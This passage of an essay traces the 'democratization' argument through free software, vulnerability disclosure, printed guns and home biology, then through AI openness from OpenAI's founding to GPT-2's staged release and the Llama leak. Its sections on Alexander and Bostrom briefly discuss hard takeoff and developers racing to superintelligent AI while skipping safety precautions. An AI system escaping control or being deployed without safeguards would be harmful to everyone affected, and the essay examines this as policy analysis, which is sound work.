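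Von Hippel's favourite cases involve individuals. In 1978 Larry Stanley, a windsurfer in Hawaii, fitted his board with footstraps so he would not lose it in mid-jump. Within a couple of days his friends had straps too, and by 1998 a large share of the boards on sale included features that surfers like him had invented. Von Hippel argues that people modify products themselves because manufacturers design for the average customer. Even a custom bootmaker has reason to use the materials already in the workshop, while a climber wants the boot that fits her technique.

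He reports that between 10% and nearly 40% of users develop or modify products, depending on the field. About half of the studies behind this range were not designed to measure how common innovation is, so the true rates could be lower. In a sample of people who used the security features of Apache, a free web server, 19% had altered the software to suit their needs, and they were more satisfied with it than the rest, though people who run web servers are not typical software users. Most innovation in his studies comes from what he calls lead users, who meet a need earlier than others and expect to gain a lot from solving it. Others benefit because lead users often publish what they have made.

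Nearly everyone who owns a phone or visits a website now uses free software, though most don't know it and few have read any of its code.

### What free software is worth, and to whom

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of this shared work in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School paper. They counted the lines of code in the packages that companies used most at the end of 2020. They then used a standard cost model to convert lines into hours of work, and wage data to convert hours into money, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*.

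Rewriting all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion. To find what companies would lose without open-source software, the three economists multiplied each package's cost by the estimated number of companies using it, which gave $8.8 trillion. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so without open-source software they would have had to spend about three and a half times as much.

The larger figure is based on the assumption that every company would write its own copy of everything. Chad Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that some company would surely write each program once and sell it to the rest. *The Value of Open Source Software* considers this possibility in an appendix and estimates the value at only $177 million. That seems much too low, because a seller would have to recover the cost of writing the software, which the same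 paper puts at $4.15 billion. The larger figure is too high because it counts the cost of writing the same software many times.

Some other choices raise the estimate and others lower it. Hoffmann and colleagues left out operating systems, including Linux. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that counting lines of code misses non-technical work and maintenance, which a program needs for as long as people use it.

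About 3,000 developers account for around 95% of the $8.8 trillion, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. That share depends on the same method as the $8.8 trillion estimate, but it fits von Hippel's finding that a small minority of users do most of the innovating.

Open-source developers keep little of the value they create. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) says they earn a return indirectly, through reputation, job offers, consulting and paid extras such as a hosted version. Most of these depend on users reading the documentation, reporting bugs or asking questions, and a programmer whose AI assistant picks and installs the packages may do none of this. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports on a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. Of the maintainers who replied, 60% were unpaid hobbyists and 24% maintained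 code as part of a salaried job. Some of the unpaid maintainers, 16% of all respondents, wanted to stay unpaid. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers surveyed had quit a project and another 36% had considered it.

Some companies have benefited from free software. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that it raised productivity only in firms that already had complementary capabilities. Singh, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2026), in *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development*, followed 977 American high-tech firms from 2001 to 2025. Of these, 231 began developing products openly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose by 4% to 5% compared with firms that did not. Firms that open their code may differ from others in ways that also raise profits, but several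 statistical methods meant to correct for this gave similar results.

Part of the gain came from higher revenue per employee, but only where outside volunteers did more than about 35% of the work. The most profitable firms also spent heavily on research, which Singh and colleagues think they needed to judge and use what volunteers sent them. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) likewise describes firms that contribute code as gaining an advantage over firms that only take it. Most of the money from free software goes to companies with the staff to use it well, even though the software is available to everyone on the same terms.

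The harm from free software comes mainly from neglect. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems, before most of them had installed the altered version. The attacker had spent about two years helping the program's overworked volunteer maintainer and had earned the right to publish new versions. Attackers also plant back doors in closed products, as Russian spies did in SolarWinds' network software in 2020, so it is hard to say whether openness raises the risk overall.

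Nobody can effectively withdraw free software. In March 2016 a programmer deleted left-pad, eleven lines of code he had written, from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Thousands of projects that depended on it stopped building, and npm restored the code within hours, as his licence allowed.

### Published flaws and ready-made attacks

A flaw in widely used software gives power to anyone who knows about it. In the 1990s many security researchers concluded that companies ignored private reports of flaws and began publishing the details. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, that publicity would force the company to fix it, and that customers deserved the chance to protect themselves. Most researchers now warn the company first and publish after a deadline, often 90 days.

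H. D. Moore, a security researcher, extended the argument from information to tools in 2003 when he released Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks that people could run against their own systems. A small company could then check its defences without hiring an expert to write an attack. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still gives away the basic version while selling a more convenient one. Defenders who don't use Metasploit themselves also benefit when they hire a testing firm that does.

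Criminals also use Metasploit, a free hacking tool. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software, and about a tenth of them ran Metasploit. Some of the servers probably belonged to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't show how many attackers would have managed without a free tool.

The evidence on published software flaws is better, and it shows that disclosure prompts both fixes and attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş of the security company Symantec searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published. They found 18 such flaws,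 which attackers had used for 312 days on average before disclosure. Secrecy had therefore failed to protect the victims, but after disclosure the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

Two further studies suggest that the timing of publication matters more than publication itself. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used decoy computers to record attacks for *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006). They found that attacks on a secret flaw grew slowly until publication and then fell quickly. When a company fixed a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped, presumably because the fix showed attackers where to look. Ransbotham and Mitra studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security firm for *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011). When researchers had published a flaw at once instead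 of warning the company first, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but there were slightly fewer attacks overall.

How much publishing a flaw helps attackers also depends on whether they would have found it anyway. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 secret software flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. That weakens the claim that criminals already know about the flaws. But the collection came from one private group of skilled researchers, and its flaws may have been unusually hard to find.

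The victims of a published hacking tool are often people who had never heard of the flaw it exploits. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, spread using an attack tool that hackers had taken from the NSA and published a month earlier. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many organizations had not installed it. NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, estimated that the attack caused more than 19,000 appointments to be cancelled, not counting those with family doctors, which nobody had tallied. Nobody could withdraw the tool, so the only remedy was to persuade millions of people to update their computers.

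### Why publication helps defenders more in some fields

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, asked what happens in fields where defenders have no fix as simple as updating a computer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. It most helps attackers with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and a ready-made tool widens it by lowering the skill attackers need. For defenders, it matters whether a good defence exists and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

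Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in the field could use it at the same time. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

Software does well on the defenders' side of the comparison. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and an automatic update delivers it to millions of machines. Other fields look worse:

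| Field | What defenders can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Software flaws | Write a fix and send it out over the internet |
| Master-key locks | Replace the locks by hand, building by building |
| Drones | Little that is cheap, because a drone can approach from any direction |
| Dangerous viruses | Develop a vaccine where one is possible; HIV still has none |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, since plans for a centrifuge do not help anyone build a shelter |

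In 2003, Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher who had earlier defeated the Clipper chip's escrow, published a weakness in lock systems where one master key opens every door in a building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair, but mechanical locks can't be fixed with a software update.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect many harmful uses of AI to be hard to fix, like flaws in locks rather than flaws in software, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned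 from differences between fields and did not measure attacks. They also left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny, which could outweigh the loss of security.

### Printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, put the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, online through his group Defense Distributed. People with a 3D printer could make almost all of it. The gun shares its name with a crude pistol that the United States made in the Second World War for resistance fighters in occupied countries. Wilson applied the democratization argument directly to weapons. He wrote on his website that governments might one day have to assume that every citizen had "near instant access to a firearm", as quoted in The New American, a conservative magazine.

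People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. AIwire (2013) reported that the State Department then ordered Defense Distributed to remove them, along with nine other designs for printable gun parts, while it decided whether they fell under the arms export rules. The department had once applied the same rules to encryption. Wilson complied, but the ABA Journal noted that people had already posted copies in other countries. The Department of Homeland Security predicted in a memo that month that the files would be as hard to control as pirated music, even if legislators banned them.

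Two years later, according to *Cody Wilson, SAF go after feds over 3-D printed gun instructions* (2015), Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department for censorship. A federal appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the order while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let Wilson publish, but several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the files again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected to both the original order and the states' case. It complained that officials had claimed the power to suppress technical information without an objective legal standard, a judge or a deadline. The government later moved most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post a ready-to-print gun design openly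 on the internet. An appeals court allowed that change to take effect in 2021, but the files stayed in circulation throughout.

American police still find few printed guns compared with other kinds. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, collected figures from about twenty cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counted 27,490 suspected home-made guns of every kind in 2023, up from 1,629 in 2017, but most of these were built from kits of factory-made parts. Police do not always record printed guns separately from kit guns, so the number of printed guns is uncertain, but it is small compared with the several hundred thousand guns that police ask the ATF to trace each year.

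Small printed parts may matter more than whole printed guns. Some people print a device that makes an ordinary pistol fire automatically. The ATF took in 5,454 of these devices, both printed and metal, between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years.

Printed guns have also appeared in notorious crimes. After Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was killed in December 2024, police said the man they arrested was carrying a partly printed pistol. In *The Future is Now* (2022), Rajan Basra of King's College London described at least nine cases in Europe and Australia since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries had made or tried to make printed guns.

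The marginal risk from printable gun files therefore varies by country. An American who wants a gun can usually buy a better one, so a printed gun mainly helps people who can't legally buy one or who want one without a serial number. In Britain or Germany, where legal guns are scarce and criminals pay a lot for illegal ones, the same file adds much more risk.

Printed guns also make more difference where people are fighting a dictatorship. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark published the FGC-9, a printable gun that needs no parts regulated as firearm parts in Europe. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, some of the people who fought back made FGC-9s because they had almost no other weapons. By most accounts they used them at close range, partly to capture better weapons, and relied on them less as rifles became available. This is the best evidence for Wilson's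 claim, and a fair number of people must have owed their first weapon to a free file. But small workshops made many of these guns for the fighters, and the army kept bombing them from the air. Several of the European extremists also chose the FGC-9.

A broader objection is that wide access to something is not automatically good. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue this in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, where they compare printed guns with a 1950s toy laboratory that came with real uranium. They want people to decide together which things everyone should have. Wilson set out to make that decision impossible to enforce, and he largely succeeded. The people who face a printed gun had no more say in its release than the people shown in Stable Diffusion's fake images had in the release of that model.

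### Home biology

Synthetic biologists try to make living things as predictable to engineer as machines. Some of the field's founders said in the early 2000s that this would let almost anyone engineer living things. Rob Carlson, one of the first synthetic biologists, wrote in 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was not far off. Amateurs formed DIYbio in 2008, and within a few years community laboratories had opened in Brooklyn, Silicon Valley and several European cities. They offered members second-hand equipment and introductory classes.

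Security experts feared what would happen if the promise came true. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that the hope and the fear relied on the same exaggeration. The three social scientists from King's College London spent years attending scientific and security meetings, and they tested their account at a workshop of 23 specialists. They chose quotations to illustrate the pattern, so the quotations don't show how many experts held each view.

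Their main point is that having materials and information does not make someone able to use them. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot easily write down. Some of it is manual. Members of a Manchester group that had built its own machine for copying DNA found that the hardest step was getting tiny samples into a gel, and the more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn. Some of it is spread across teams whose members know different things. Students in iGEM, an annual competition to build biological systems, repeated failed experiments over and over even with professors guiding them. One student who had planned to learn laboratory work gave up within weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics.

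Jefferson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a 2002 experiment in which a university team made poliovirus from published genetic information and mail-order DNA. Commentators warned that terrorists could now follow the recipe. But one of the hardest steps relied on craft skills in that laboratory, and the published protocol gave no sign of the difficulty. Participants at the workshop compared biology to aircraft building, where standard parts have made planes more reliable but haven't enabled members of the public to build an airliner.

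Some of this evidence is out of date. The price of made-to-order DNA, which had been stuck at around 30 cents a letter, has since fallen several-fold. AI models can now answer a beginner's questions at every step, which no handbook could do in 2014. Their answers can explain a technique but don't give the beginner manual skill, and the 2014 article cannot show how far good explanations make up for the lack of it.

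The community laboratories have mostly provided education, along with some inexpensive equipment. Their best-known projects were more ambitious. In 2013 a team that had started at BioCurious, the Silicon Valley laboratory, raised about $484,000 from some 8,400 people to create a plant that glowed in the dark. The team gave up in 2017 without delivering one. Light Bio, a company working from professional research, began selling a glowing petunia in 2024. The Open Insulin Project, which amateurs and scientists started in Oakland in 2015 to make cheap insulin, had not supplied any to patients ten years later.

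The largest commercial success came from the problem that had defeated beginners in Manchester, moving small amounts of liquid from one tube to another. Will Canine, a member of the Brooklyn laboratory Genspace, helped to found Opentrons, which makes inexpensive robots that do this. Home biology helped the public most through these robots, which went mainly to professional laboratories and processed coronavirus tests in New York during the pandemic.

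No known outbreak or attack has been traced to a community laboratory. Careful rules may be part of the reason. BioCurious gives everyone a safety briefing, whatever their training, and a committee has to approve work with organisms that are not on its list. The FBI also sends staff to talk to amateur groups. But the difficulty of the work probably protects the public at least as much, and that protection would weaken if the work became easy. The main known risk has been to the amateurs themselves. Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits to the public, injected himself with a gene-editing treatment in front of an audience in 2017, and said a few months later that he feared someone would get hurt copying him.

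### The cases beside encryption

Intermediaries spread the benefits of encryption, free software and security testing to people who would never have used the original tools. Printed guns have no large legal intermediaries, so they reached only the people willing to make them and the people they made them for. In home biology, the materials were easy to buy, but the skill stayed with professionals.

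| Case | Who used the tool directly | Who gained | Who was harmed, and the marginal risk | Could anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Programmers, activists and others willing to manage keys | More than a billion people, through messaging apps and browsers | Victims of crimes that it hides; PGP added little risk, automatic encryption more | No, but governments can press the companies that offer it |
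| Free software | Programmers and firms with technical staff | Almost everyone online, through products; profits go mainly to firms | Unpaid maintainers, and users of neglected code; the risk compared with closed software is unclear | No; npm restored code that its writer had deleted |
| Hacking tools and published flaws | Security testers and criminals | Customers of firms that test and fix their systems | People whose systems nobody had updated; the risk is highest just after publication | No, but a fix can make an attack useless |
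| Printed guns | Hobbyists, criminals, extremists and rebels | Some fighters in Myanmar, for a time | People threatened or shot; the added risk is small in the United States and larger where guns are scarce | No; takedown orders came after about 100,000 downloads |
| Home biology | Trained biologists and a few thousand amateurs | Students, and laboratories that bought cheaper equipment | Chiefly self-experimenters; little added risk while the work stays difficult | Not the knowledge, but suppliers can refuse to sell materials |

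## How did the argument enter AI, from OpenAI's founding to the Llama leak?

OpenAI's founders made the democratization argument for AI in December 2015, before they had built anything to release. In May of that year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a board of five would decide how to do so when the answer wasn't obvious. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

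OpenAI's founders wrote in their founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the statement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence on distribution, but the copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) leaves out "safely".

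The founders were less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, even an AI that surpassed human intelligence. Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs working together would stop the occasional bad actor. In 2026, Zuckerberg made much the same prediction about police and armies.

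Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, asked who would define the "good outcome" that OpenAI promised, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). Altman's private plan left that decision to the five board members. The founders proposed to democratize the use of AI while keeping its governance to themselves.

The founders also had a practical reason to promise openness. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Google and Facebook could pay far more, but many researchers wanted to publish, since published work builds a reputation. Altman had written privately about individual empowerment months earlier, so the recruiting motive doesn't show that the founders were insincere. Openness served both their ideals and their recruitment, and either reason could weaken later.

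### Would openness make AI safer?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied within a week. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. Dr. Amoral works faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and keep their lead. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the finished system first, so the most careless developer in the world would set the pace for everyone.

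Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. There would then be many roughly equal systems, and it would matter who owned them. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks, leaving no time to balance one system against another. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answers that the first human-level AI will need computing resources that only a few institutions have. A project to build it would therefore be hard to keep secret, and governments could stop it.

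Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work had prompted many of these worries, made a more careful case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017), which looked mainly at the prompt publication of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected openness to do good in the short term, since more people could use existing techniques at little cost. But he worried about the final stage of a race to build superintelligent AI, when openness would bring the competitors closer together.

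If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a developer with a two-year lead can wait for it, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. The same applies if the safe version runs more slowly than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one of them will skip the precautions.

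Bostrom agreed with advocates of democratization that close competition makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize advanced AI. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining advantages are computing power and data, so influence would tend to follow existing wealth. He also doubted that a crowd of AIs would police one another, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

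AI has so far improved over years rather than weeks, with several companies close behind the leader. This is closer to the scenario in which Alexander thought OpenAI's plan was reasonable, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument about pausing, which depends only on competitors being close behind.

### What the founders had agreed in private

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".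 Musk answered, "Yup."

That March, Greg Brockman, another founder, made a milder version of the same point in a draft reply to a fact-checker at the magazine Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back a dangerous technology. The company's stated mission changed too. Its founding statement had promised to distribute AI itself, but an undated early web page promises to distribute the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as widely as possible.

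Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. OpenAI (2024) published the "Yup" exchange to show that he had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits, including whether the founders had broken a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026; Michigan Public, 2026).

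### GPT-2

OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, in 2018, but it treated GPT-2 differently. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It also made factual errors, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

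On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but not the full model, training data or training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other laboratories could rebuild the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

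Many researchers were annoyed. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Others pointed out the irony of the name OpenAI. Outsiders also could not fully check the results without the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, sets out a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but its author did not say that OpenAI was wrong.

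OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages:

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model might help people deceive and abuse others |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good; partners would study the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
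| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing the model, but showed little technical understanding and shared no clearly malicious code. Their interest faded by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted it. OpenAI's public warning about misuse may therefore have drawn the interest of the people it warned about. OpenAI also could not see much of what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and several governments had experimented with the model.

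Outside partners did some of the testing. In Cornell's test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

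Detecting the model's writing proved difficult. In November, OpenAI published a program that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that it was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and the program wrongly flags 5% of human writing. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

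By then, withholding the largest version of GPT-2 achieved little. Two students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had rebuilt GPT-2 too, but decided not to publish his version after talking with other researchers. OpenAI also argued that the full release seemed to add little risk, because readers rated the largest model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest 6.72. But OpenAI was comparing it with the next largest only because it had released that version itself three months earlier. The largest model's lead over the version from May, which scored 6.07, was about four times as large.

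### What came of the fears

GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. A federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. In his tests, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss withdrew the comments after the experiment. No large campaign that relied on GPT-2 is known, though a successful one would have been hard to spot.

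Solaiman and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this. It was difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, so a spammer could do as well by copying old text. Later models made most of that checking unnecessary. Researchers at Stanford and Georgetown tested propaganda written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on about 8,200 Americans. Of those who read a GPT-3 article, 43.5% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 24.4% of those who read neither. NewsGuard, which rates news websites, counted 49 sites made up mostly of AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later.

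OpenAI had therefore correctly predicted the misuses several years in advance. Some of them also involved its own closed models. In May 2024 it reported shutting down accounts used by five covert influence campaigns, none of which had gained much of an audience. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the misuse, but it let OpenAI notice these users and cut them off.

Critics concluded from GPT-2 that AI companies exaggerate danger, and the episode became a standard reply to later warnings. It is fair evidence about OpenAI's forecast for that model but weak evidence about stronger ones. Defenders of caution valued the practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to create them. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had released its own model in stages, praised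 the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". The nine-month delay produced a detector, a set of sample outputs and a template for sharing models with partners. But academics could not test the full model during that time, and there is no sign that the public was better prepared for fake text at the end.

### Paid access and volunteer copies

OpenAI stopped releasing weights with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it began offering the model through a paid interface to people on a waiting list. The company said that sales would pay for research, that few others could run a model that large, and that it could cut off anyone who used the service for spam or harassment. That September it gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before, an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

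The paid interface addressed the weakness that GPT-2 had exposed, since OpenAI could now change its mind after a release. It also suited OpenAI because the company was short of money, and its leaders had concluded in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that some observers noticed the secrecy began just as the models became valuable. Both motives favoured a closed model, so we can't tell from the decision how much each one mattered. Musk complained on Twitter that the Microsoft deal seemed "the opposite of open". He had agreed in 2016 to withhold science as AI drew near, which is different from selling exclusive rights to it.

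In July 2020, a group of volunteers who had met online formed EleutherAI to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. One founder, Leahy, had earlier decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. He now argued that large companies had such models anyway and that independent safety researchers needed one to study. EleutherAI published an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, then models of 6 billion parameters in 2021 and 20 billion in 2022. Google and CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the computing power, so the volunteers still depended on firms with large data centres.

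Researchers gained the most. Stoltz and colleagues still recommend that social scientists start with small open models, because repeating a study requires being able to run the same model again. The 6-billion-parameter model also provided an early case of the abuse OpenAI had predicted. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, retrained it on posts from one of 4chan's most hateful boards and used it to run bots there, which posted about 15,000 messages in a day. He called it a prank, and many researchers condemned him for experimenting on people without their consent.

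Meta adopted the language of democratization in May 2022, when it announced OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, under the heading "Democratizing access to large-scale language models". The access was for research, and Meta did not permit commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the largest, and Meta chose who received it. Meta also published its engineers' logbook, which recorded the crashes and restarts of the training run and helped outsiders understand how such models are made.

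BLOOM, which the BigScience volunteers finished that July, went further by letting people download all 176 billion parameters without applying, though the licence prohibited a list of harmful uses. The volunteers had trained it on a French public supercomputer. But at the usual two bytes per parameter, the model needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has, so hardly any of the volunteers could have run it at home.

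### The Llama leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Its engineers had trained the smaller ones on much more text than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of their tests. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers and officials who applied, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March someone posted the weights publicly. Meta tried to have the copies removed, without much success. Seger and colleagues call the leak predictable, since Meta had sent the files to many people and needed all of them to keep the files private.

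Llama's small size made the leak important. Within days Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, published software that stored each weight in about half a byte with little loss of quality. The version with 7 billion weights then took up roughly 4 gigabytes and ran on a laptop. Later in March, researchers at Stanford trained that version on 52,000 instructions and answers, most of them generated by one of OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model in a small comparison. The researchers took down their public demonstration about a week later, citing its cost and the model's false statements, but left the method and data online.

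In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had released Llama with few safeguards and must have known it would spread. They said, for example, that Llama would write a letter in which the sender poses as someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT would refuse. The scam already existed and a person could write such a letter in minutes, so the marginal risk came from a program's ability to write thousands of them, each suited to its victim.

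Meta responded to the leak by opening further. On 18 July it released Llama 2, which both researchers and businesses could download and use, giving smaller firms a free alternative to OpenAI. Zuckerberg said that openness would improve safety because more people could find and fix problems. The licence was not open source in the usual sense. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, such as Google, needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the outputs to improve a rival language model, which ruled out Alpaca's method.

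OpenAI had moved away from open release. Sutskever said in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", although the company published open weights again in 2025 and Meta later closed some of its own models. Stable Diffusion had meanwhile given the public its first widely used open model in August 2022. The leak of the first Llama also weakened the case against releasing Llama 2, because opponents had to show what further harm it would do when the first was already on thousands of computers. OpenAI had similarly made the full GPT-2 seem less risky by releasing a smaller version first.

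## Who gained and who was harmed when Stable Diffusion was released?

Six months before Llama leaked, the London start-up Stability AI deliberately gave away Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In training, a computer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description.

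Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York company that makes video software, led the work on Stable Diffusion, using a method they had published with colleagues. Stability AI supplied computing power, and LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the index of captioned web images used for training. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI also acknowledged help from EleutherAI, the volunteers who built open equivalents of GPT-3, and said the model would let billions of people make art within seconds.

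### What rivals allowed, and what Mostaque argued

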